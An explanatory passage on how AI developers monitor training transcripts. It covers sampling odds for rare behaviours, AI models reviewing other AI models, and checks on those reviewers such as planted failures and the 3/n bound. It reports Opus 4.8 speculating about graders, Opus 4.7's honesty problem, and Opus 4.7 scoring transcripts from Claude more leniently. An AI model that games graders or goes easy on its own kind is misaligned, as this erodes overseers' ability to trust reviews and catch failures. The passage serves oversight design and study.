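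Nobody can read all the transcripts, but a random sample can reveal common habits. About 3,000 random transcripts are very likely to include a behaviour as common as Opus 4.8's speculation about graders. Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If a behaviour occurs once in a million attempts, a sample of 300,000 transcripts has only about a 26% chance of including it. For dangerous actions, developers therefore need monitors that cover every attempt, with people checking a sample of the attempts they don't flag.

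### Can AI check AI?

With this much material, AI systems have to do most of the reading, and they could share the faults they are looking for. Anthropic used Opus 4.7, which had its own problem with honesty, to review the training of Opus 4.8. The company also tested whether its models judge Claude more leniently by having them score the same kind of transcripts and telling them that either Claude or another AI had produced them. Opus 4.7 favoured Claude by up to 0.4 points on a 10-point scale, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias.

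That bias is small, but the test covers only one way a reviewer can fail. All the transcripts came from a smaller model, so the results don't show what happens when a reviewer recognises its own style without being told. Even an unbiased reviewer could miss the same things as the model it is reviewing, because both had learned to overlook them.

Developers can reduce this risk with checks that don't rely on the AI reviewer's own account of how well it did. They can use AI reviewers from other companies, plant known failures to see whether the reviewer catches them, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If people read 300 of these and find no serious problem, developers can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the passed transcripts contain a serious problem that a person would recognise (the 3/n bound).

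Good records also don't force anyone to act on them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees and adds that determined people can get around any set of rules. This is a fair objection to treating complete records as proof of safety. But if a company overrules a warning from its own monitors, a dated record of who raised it and who decided to continue makes that decision much harder to deny.
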